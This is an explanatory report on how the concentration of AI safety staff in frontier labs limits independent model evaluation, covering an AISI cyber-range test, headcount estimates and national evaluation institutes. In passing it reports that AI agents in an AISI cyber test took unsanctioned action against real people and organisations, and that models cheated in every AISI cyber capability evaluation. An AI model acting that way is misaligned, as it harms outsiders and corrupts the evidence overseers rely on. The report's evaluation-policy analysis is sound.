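# The concentration of AI safety talent in a few labs and its effect on independent evaluation worldwide

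## What independent evaluation is and why staffing might limit it

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people whom a company neither employs nor controls test its AI models or its claims about their safety. The few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. But they also earn money by releasing those models, so governments, customers and the public have reason to want independent evaluation as well. It may be hard to get because the labs employ many of the people who know how to run the tests.

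Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that publishing more information cannot replace outside testing, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Some of these researchers work for organisations that would carry out the recommended audits, which gives them a stake in the proposal but does not weaken the point about confidentiality.

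In this report, safety talent means people with the technical skill to find, measure or reduce dangerous behaviour in AI models. An evaluator is an organisation outside the labs that does independent evaluation. Access is what a lab lets an evaluator see or use, from the public model up to unreleased models, their internals, company records and staff. Evaluation capacity is the amount and quality of independent evaluation that evaluators can deliver in time to matter. The definition includes timing because a thorough test that ends a month after a model's release can come too late to affect the release.

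### One evaluation, step by step

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a good example of independent evaluation on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The test uses most of the general method that AISI set out in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

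Evaluators start by defining the risk. They trace a path from something a model can do to a harm in the world, then choose which ability along that path to measure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test, Zero Energy, which measured whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit a way into a carefully designed business network with no planted weaknesses. Defining the risk requires people who understand the harm, such as security specialists or chemists, more than people who understand AI. It often also requires secret information about likely attackers, which gives a government body an advantage over a university.

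Next, evaluators build the tasks. The cheapest are sets of questions. Subject experts write a marking guide, a second AI model marks the answers, and the evaluators check its marks against those of human experts. Other tasks ask a model to work as an agent, taking many actions in a row, for example to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists spend hours probing a model by hand. The most expensive tests are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Zero Energy is a cyber range, which AISI describes as an expert-built network of machines, services and vulnerabilities for measuring attacks from start to finish. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security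 firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Building evaluation tasks takes professional attackers and software engineers, and the engineers have to contain the model as well as test it. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its testing systems.

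Once the tasks are ready, evaluators try to get the strongest possible performance from the model, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the tester gave it a clumsy prompt or too few tools, and such a failure is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could get out of it. So evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training, and write software around it (a "scaffold") that lets it use tools and try again. They also look for ways past the safeguards, or ask the company to turn them off, as they were for Zero Energy. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Testers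 can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets apart.

Elicitation is the step that depends most directly on safety talent. It requires machine-learning engineers with long experience of working on similar models, which few places outside a lab offer. Even AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff who have the most experience testing the model.

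Evaluation results are rarely as clear as they were on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none. Constantin gives the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On an earlier and easier range with 32 steps, by contrast, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Counting steps shows how close a model is to an ability it does not yet have, which a pass or fail would hide. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is worth little until someone has read through what the model did, so measurement needs patient readers of long transcripts as well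 as statisticians.

Then somebody has to judge what the result implies. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes a capability score, which measures potential, from actual harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are in place. Zero Energy had no defenders watching the network, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability but not that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Still, AISI said the result supports OpenAI's own view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Judging such results takes knowledge of the field and of the test's flaws, and a willingness to publish an answer that the company or the government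 may dislike.

The final step is the report, much of which AISI writes before it receives a model. It drafts and reviews the methods, the form of the results and the headline claims it expects to make, so that little remains to argue about under pressure. Under its 2024 scheme, a light automated round takes one to two weeks, and the deepest kind of testing takes several weeks. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model the following week, and the public report appeared about two weeks after that. Four days of testing were enough only because they followed five months of building, so an evaluator that waits for a model to arrive before hiring people will be too late to test it. Reporting also needs writers who can explain a technical finding to officials without revealing the company's secrets or giving instructions for misuse.

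### Who does the evaluating

AISI is a public institute that the UK government set up in 2023. By its own count, it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, but it has no power to stop a release. The trade association techUK (2024) explained early on that AISI is not a regulator and does not intend its tests to certify a system as "safe". The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and has the legal power to demand documents from a company or evaluate a model itself.

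METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI models can finish on their own. University groups often work on evaluation methods. Stephen Casper of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, co-wrote *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common way to describe how much evaluators get to see.

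Audit firms do the work commercially. The nearest current example is Irregular, a security company that tests models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on the hard tasks of one test suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a task at the top level, "Elite". An audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe would cover the whole company, including its information security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

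### The argument in four premises

The worry about staffing is easy to state in a sentence and harder to defend, because it rests on four separate claims:

1. A few frontier labs employ a large share of the world's safety talent.
2. The labs' hiring leaves evaluators with fewer or less skilled staff than they would otherwise have.
3. Staff are what limits evaluation, so that fewer staff means less or worse evaluation.
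4. People inside the labs cannot supply independent scrutiny themselves.

If all four premises hold, the concentration of talent weakens independent evaluation worldwide. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to a drain, meaning that the labs' hiring leaves evaluators with less capacity overall than they would otherwise have.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If the first is false and most safety talent already works outside the labs, evaluators could replace the people they lose, and concentration would not explain a shortage. If the second is false, the labs may employ thousands of safety researchers without taking any from evaluators. They might hire people who would otherwise have gone into finance or physics, or train newcomers who later leave for a public institute. Testing the second claim requires comparing evaluators' current staffing with what it would have been if the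 labs had hired less, which nobody can observe directly.

The third premise fails if evaluators run short of something else before they run short of staff. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Hiring fifty more engineers would not help an institute if the lab withheld its unreleased model or shared it only for a weekend. The fourth premise would fail if lab employees could judge their own employer's models as reliably and as openly as outsiders do. In that case, a tester's move from an institute to a lab would not reduce scrutiny.

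Each premise may be true in some cases and false in others. Staffing may be the limit for cyber testing but not for biology testing, or in one country but not in another. A country that never had any evaluators has lost none to the labs, though the labs' pay may be one reason it cannot recruit any.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Chandar and Frazier (2026), of Stanford and the University of Texas, warn that society could lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. They describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, and they call the place where AI expertise now gathers the "Silicon Tower". They also argue that lab researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, so equally able people outside the labs fall behind in knowledge that money alone cannot restore. However, they write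 about professors and students in general, not the much smaller group who test models for danger. The essay supports the first premise and makes the second plausible, but it does not establish either for evaluators.

*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a job in OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. The University of Toronto lost a professor, but it is hard to tell whether independent evaluators also lost a potential recruit, because that depends on what Tsimerman would have done otherwise.

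Many people in the field think safety staff should work in the labs, where the danger is. Research on a model's internals needs the model, its training records and a great deal of computing power, most of which only the labs have. According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind to get the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires. A safety researcher inside a lab can also fix a fault before release, while an outside tester can only report it.

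Geoffrey Irving joined the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) after leading safety-related teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving grants that technical safety work is critically important and that it would be bad if everyone left it for work close to government. But Irving argues that all of safety is understaffed, and that technical work that informs policy is even shorter of people, especially senior researchers. Irving also argues that safety work in labs speeds up AI progress as a whole. Irving wrote the piece in October 2024 and ended it by inviting readers to apply for a job at the institute, so its account of the shortage is dated and comes from someone with a stake in hiring.

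The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone can accept all four premises, agree that evaluation suffers, and still hold that the world is safer with the best people inside the labs, because building models better improves safety more than checking them better does. That would be a judgement about whether weaker evaluation is worth accepting, and would leave open whether evaluation is in fact weaker, and by how much.

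Medicine is a useful comparison because rich countries have recruited doctors and nurses from poorer ones for decades, and researchers have studied the effects on the health services those workers left. Governments have also tried many of the remedies that people might propose for AI, including recruitment codes and compulsory service. However, a nurse leaving a rural clinic differs in some important ways from an engineer leaving a testing institute.

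## How much safety talent works inside the labs

The first premise is that a few frontier labs employ a large share of the world's safety talent. Testing it requires counting the people who work on safety inside and outside the labs. Two recent counts of those inside differ by a factor of more than four.

### Two counts of safety staff

The broader count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), was posted on the online forum LessWrong. It lists organisations doing technical AI safety work and estimates the full-time staff of each, for a total of 604 people in 67 active organisations as of September 2025. Four companies employ 90 of them, or about 15%: Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5.

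On these figures, the premise that safety talent is concentrated in a few labs looks false. AISI has 50 technical staff, METR has 31, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has 19. Together they have more than the four companies combined. McAleese lists no other organisations under evaluation, so about one in six people on the list works for a specialist evaluator.

The second count covers only labs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, gives what it calls "a rough estimate" of safety staffing. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, reports the estimate as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and reportedly two or three were at xAI. That leaves roughly 170 at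 Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with 70 in McAleese's count.

Olson meant the number as a criticism, and wrote that the people keeping AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. For independent evaluation, the worry is instead that the labs' safety teams are too large, because larger teams hold more of the world's safety talent.

Using Olson's figures in McAleese's list raises the labs' share from 15% to 42%. McAleese counts 604 people, 90 of them at the four companies, which leaves 514 elsewhere. Olson's 373 plus McAleese's 5 for Meta makes 378 people in the labs and 892 in all.

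| Who is counted | In the labs | Outside | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures throughout | 90 | 514 | 15% |
| Olson's figures for the labs, McAleese's for everyone else | 378 | 514 | 42% |
| The same, with 50% more people outside | 378 | 771 | 33% |
| The same, with twice as many people outside | 378 | 1,028 | 27% |
| Olson's figures for the labs, with non-technical staff added outside | 378 | 994 | 28% |

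The 42% is probably too high, because it compares a loose count of lab staff with a strict count of everyone else. Mentat points out that the column leaves "safety" undefined, although alignment research, red teaming, policy and trust-and-safety work (dealing with users who abuse a product) are different jobs. If Olson's 373 include policy staff, a fair comparison should also count policy staff outside the labs. McAleese separately counts about 500 non-technical people, including 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Twenty of the 500 work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adding the other 480 to the outside total lowers the labs' share to 28%.

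Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two counts comes from OpenAI, where McAleese counts 15 people and Olson about 200. The six months between the counts explain little of the gap, since McAleese estimates that technical safety staff grow by 21% a year, or about 10% in six months.

### How far to trust the counts

McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. McAleese called the final number for each "an intuitive guess". For the labs, McAleese read the research agendas and counted teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so an engineer who spends half the week on safety was not counted. Readers were surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and one thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than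 40 people. McAleese conceded that both figures could be too low.

The first version of the list also mistakenly included two rows for Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, one with 10 staff and the other with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese merged them into one row with 30 staff, and the total fell from 620 to 604. The correction changes the labs' share by less than half a percentage point.

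The people missing from the outside total matter much more. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out university researchers who do the same work under another name. The academic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI", and McAleese agreed that the count misses such people. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and asked whether the true present total might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that the new version covers more organisations and also assumes that each has had its present size since its founding, which inflates the early years. For example, it gives DeepMind 30 safety staff in 2010. The reader's range is therefore only a guess, but the middle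 rows of the table show the labs' share if the range is right and all the missing people work elsewhere. With McAleese's own low figures for the labs and twice as many people outside, the share would be 8%.

Some of the 514 are not researchers, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. McAleese counts 20 people at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, and 10 at a London centre and its related programmes. Some of these staff presumably run courses and offices.

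The companies could settle much of this by reporting their safety headcounts under one fixed definition. Those figures, collected from evaluators as well, would be more useful than another estimate from LinkedIn. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades eight leading AI companies, already includes a company survey with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

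Olson's other figure, that safety staff make up 3.4% of the four labs' workforce, doesn't help test the premise that safety talent is concentrated in a few labs. It measures the priority the labs give safety relative to their other work, and it falls whenever a lab hires salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in an analysis of job advertisements from March 2026 that sales and related roles had grown over the past year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), nearly half of the total that Olson gave for all four labs in March. The safety team's share of Anthropic's staff could have fallen over that period even if the team had doubled in size.

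### What researchers publish

Counting published papers helps check the headcounts because it includes work by university researchers, whom McAleese's list leaves out. In July 2026, researchers released a classification of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three large machine-learning conferences. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers, and it classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The number rose from 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. The boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness or truthfulness is fuzzy, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

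Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the organisations that McAleese counts. The group searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the frontier labs. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the group could retrieve had one, about 16%. The search misses some links, such as a mentor thanked in an appendix, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result. Several hundred papers a year have no such link, and most of them have more than one author, which suggests that far more than 604 people can do some kind of safety research, even if many do it part-time.

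Few of them work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, the problem that matters most here. Only 55 of the 2,328 papers are on that subject, against 657 on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Three papers are about biological risk. The count of 55 somewhat understates the relevant skill, because another 286 papers deal with red teaming and testers often publish their results in reports that never go to a conference. Still, someone who has spent a doctorate on interpretability would have a lot to learn before designing a cyber range like Zero Energy. Universities have produced many safety researchers but few people trained to do what AISI does.

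The labs' rank in this literature depends on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS ranks first with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If each paper is credited to every organisation its authors belong to, the labs rank highest, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

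Part of the change comes from the rules for assigning credit. A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own staff led the work, while a training programme gets credit for hosting a paper even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgments. The group also admits it was lax in crediting Mila. The rest of the change arises because lab researchers often supervise trainees or join university projects. The resulting papers count only for MATS or the university on the first measure, but also for the lab on the second. DeepMind staff co-authored 65 papers that DeepMind did not lead.

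Even on the measure that favours them, the three labs are named on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a different set of articles, ranks Google among the three biggest producers of AI safety research, alongside Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Tsinghua University comes fifth, and every other institution in the top ten is American. Carnegie Mellon leads when the ranking includes only highly cited articles.

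Publication counts understate the labs' share of safety research. Labs have commercial reasons to keep some of their research private, and they publish much of the rest on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, has a separate site for alignment research, and many of the posts there never become conference papers. Correcting for this would raise the labs' share by an unknown amount, but the correction would have to be very large to show that most safety research happens inside them.

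### Headcount, seniority and knowledge

"Concentration" can mean that the labs have most of the people who work on AI safety, most of the experienced ones, or most of the knowledge about the newest models. The evidence differs for each.

On the figures above, the five labs employ between 8% and 42% of safety staff, and a value near the middle seems more likely than either end. That is a large share for five companies, but most safety staff work elsewhere, spread across many organisations. The 514 people outside the labs on McAleese's list belong to 63 organisations, an average of about eight each, and only six of those organisations have 20 or more. An evaluation needs several kinds of specialist at once, so many small groups cannot do the work that a few large ones could. This scattering may hold evaluators back as much as the labs' share of staff does.

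Seniority is harder to measure, because neither count separates a new graduate from someone who has run a research team for ten years. AI safety research fellowships expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times McAleese's total for the whole technical field, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But experienced researchers who can supervise these newcomers are scarce. Hiring managers told MATS that they look for people who can work with little supervision, because they have too few senior staff to provide it. An evaluator that loses a senior researcher to a lab may therefore also lack the supervision it needs to make use of several junior ones.

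It is uncertain whether the labs employ most of the senior safety researchers. Lab researchers often appear on papers that others lead, as supervisors do, which would fit with their being senior. But university staff also supervise, and McAleese lists a dozen active research groups headed by named academics, including Dawn Song, David Bau and Jacob Steinhardt. Geoffrey Irving complained in 2024 that work close to government lacked senior researchers, but they could have been in labs or universities, or there may have been too few of them.

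The labs have a near-monopoly on knowledge of unreleased models. Their staff know how a new model was trained and how it has gone wrong so far, while outsiders learn this only if the lab tells them or after working with the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Its chapter on responsible AI adds that the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

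The concentration of knowledge about particular models has little to do with how many people the labs employ. If half of OpenAI's safety staff moved to public institutes, much of what they know about today's models would be out of date within a year, and they would not learn about the next model as their former colleagues would. Labs also keep secrets from each other, so an Anthropic researcher may know no more about OpenAI's unreleased models than a professor does. Evaluators can hire people who know how to test models, but they can get current knowledge of a particular model only from the company building it.

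## Who can evaluate models outside the labs, country by country

The three public bodies that matter most for independent evaluation are the UK's AISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office. AISI has plenty of technical staff but cannot force a company to do anything. The AI Office can, but it is short of staff. The US centre is in the same country as most of the labs, but it has a small budget and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing. Some other countries have smaller institutes, but most have none.

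### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives AISI roughly 100 employees, probably counting only technical staff.

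The same article puts the government's backing for AISI at £360 million (about $480 million). AISI's annual budget is about eight times the US centre's $10 million, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. At that rate, about $80 million a year, £360 million would last about six years.

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Transformer attributes AISI's success in hiring partly to its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy. AISI can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

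AISI does more than test individual models. It has published a report on two years of trends in its results, and it leads a coalition that has put £27 million into alignment research. It also offers its evaluation software, Inspect, for free. DSIT, the British science and technology department, calls Inspect an international reference point.

AISI's access to models depends on agreements with the major developers, and it has no regulatory power to make a company renew them. The agreements have served it well so far, and in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But companies do not tell AISI how they train their top models, and relying on them for access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests. *The UK's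 AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. In October the government announced plans to adjust legislation on AI security (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

### The United States

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In late 2024 it did much the same work as its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which lists two joint evaluations from that time, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

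In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the centre and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

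Control of the centre then began to shift to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the government could now alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

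Budget and politics explain most of this weakness, whether or not the labs hire staff away. At AISI's top salary for ordinary staff, $10 million would pay about 51 people and leave nothing for computing, so CAISSI could not match AISI's technical team even if no lab recruited its staff. The labs did not fire the director or order the centre to stop publishing, and under that order twice as many testers would still publish nothing.

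The labs may still have made things worse. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre but does not say where those people went, and some may have joined labs. High pay in industry also means that a fixed budget hires fewer engineers. Companies can also influence an evaluator through lobbying, though OpenAI, for one, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

An evaluator can move closer to the head of government and still publish. In July 2026 a British minister said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. AISI has continued to publish, most recently on Zero Energy. CAISSI stopped publishing reports months before the plan to move its officials became public.

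CAISSI may well still be testing models, since it has a role in the administration's framework under which developers voluntarily submit frontier models for testing before deployment. But outsiders can learn little about that framework. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the White House refused to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them. In July, NIST opened a separate evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Federal officials may therefore know a good deal about new models, but other governments and the public no longer get CAISSI's check on what the companies claim.

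### The European Union

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through them article by article:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from a company.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code.
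- Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.
- Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover is more than €9 billion. A company that refuses to provide information or access risks a fine for the refusal alone.

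So far the office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission describes technical talks with companies as a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

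That would take more people than the European Commission's AI Office has. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told parliament in a reply that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people together, compared with the 200 or more that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for in 2024. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules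 as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis).

The Commission's hiring rules account for much of the shortage. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Applications take months, so some candidates accept other jobs. In September 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but ten months later it had added only about 20. It also left the post of lead scientific adviser empty for nine months after applications closed, though Alessandro Abate of Oxford has since taken it.

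The AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. AISI cannot match the labs' pay either, but it has hired over 100 technical people in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The labs' pay makes recruitment harder for both bodies, so it cannot by itself explain why the AI Office has done worse at hiring. Differences in funding and hiring rules can explain this. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Evaluators also lose staff to each other, as when at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

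The EU's national authorities, which supervise many other AI systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Smaller institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia have all followed the British example, with less money and in different forms.

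| Country | Start | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a government information-technology agency, with several ministries involved |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A university research centre that had already received S$50 million |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | A government institute that works largely through outside researchers, with C$50 million over five years |
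| India | Announced January 2025 | A hub that spreads projects among universities and other partners |
| Australia | 2026 | A government institute with A$29.9 million |

These governments chose to start small, though the labs' pay may also have discouraged some recruits. Canada's budget is C$10 million a year (about US$7 million), less than CAISSI gets. India's early projects covered topics such as bias and deepfake detection, and Japan's institute began by publishing guides to evaluation and red teaming. This work is useful to companies that build products on AI models, but it takes different skills from building a cyber range.

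Evaluators also need access to the models, and more staff would not have given them that. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days later. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency as well.

The laws in these countries are also weaker than the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines at all.

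### China

China has more control over releases than any of these countries, but it uses that control mainly to police content. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering most chatbots to the public. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A model capable of breaking into a company's network could still pass easily.

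The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025, is China's body for dealing with foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities, think tanks and state laboratories, and has no large testing staff of its own. Shanghai AI Laboratory does work closer to AISI's. In 2025 it published an assessment of severe risks from Chinese and Western models, including cyberattacks and biological risks. But the laboratory also builds models, so it is less clearly an outsider than AISI.

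### What the international network shares

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. China was not a founding member. Christoph describes the network's task as developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

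The members also run joint tests. One round tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Another, which AISI published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The main purpose was to improve testing methods, for example by finding out why two teams running the same test get different results.

Small members gain from this because their staff learn by working alongside more experienced testers. They also contribute knowledge that the larger institutes lack, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Kiswahili. Sharing could in principle save them far more work. Building the Zero Energy range took far longer than testing a model on it, so a member that received the finished range would avoid most of the effort.

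But governments have good reasons to keep such tests private. A detailed test for biological weapons could help someone make one, and a company could train its model on a leaked test. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Joint tests also don't give members the right to see an unreleased model. Network members can therefore share methods and experience more easily than the capacity to test a new frontier model before its release.

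Agreements between two countries can go further. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models and exchange experts, and they ran joint evaluations within eight months. AISI's 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice and research findings.

### Nonprofit evaluators and their funders

Some of the most experienced evaluators work for nonprofits, which rely largely on donations. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme of the conference organisation TED. That grant is more than CAISSI gets in a year. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them.

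Apollo Research started in London in 2023 with grants from funders including Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Transluce, which Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded in 2024, also depends on philanthropy. It builds open tools for studying models, including software that helps testers read long transcripts of what an agent did.

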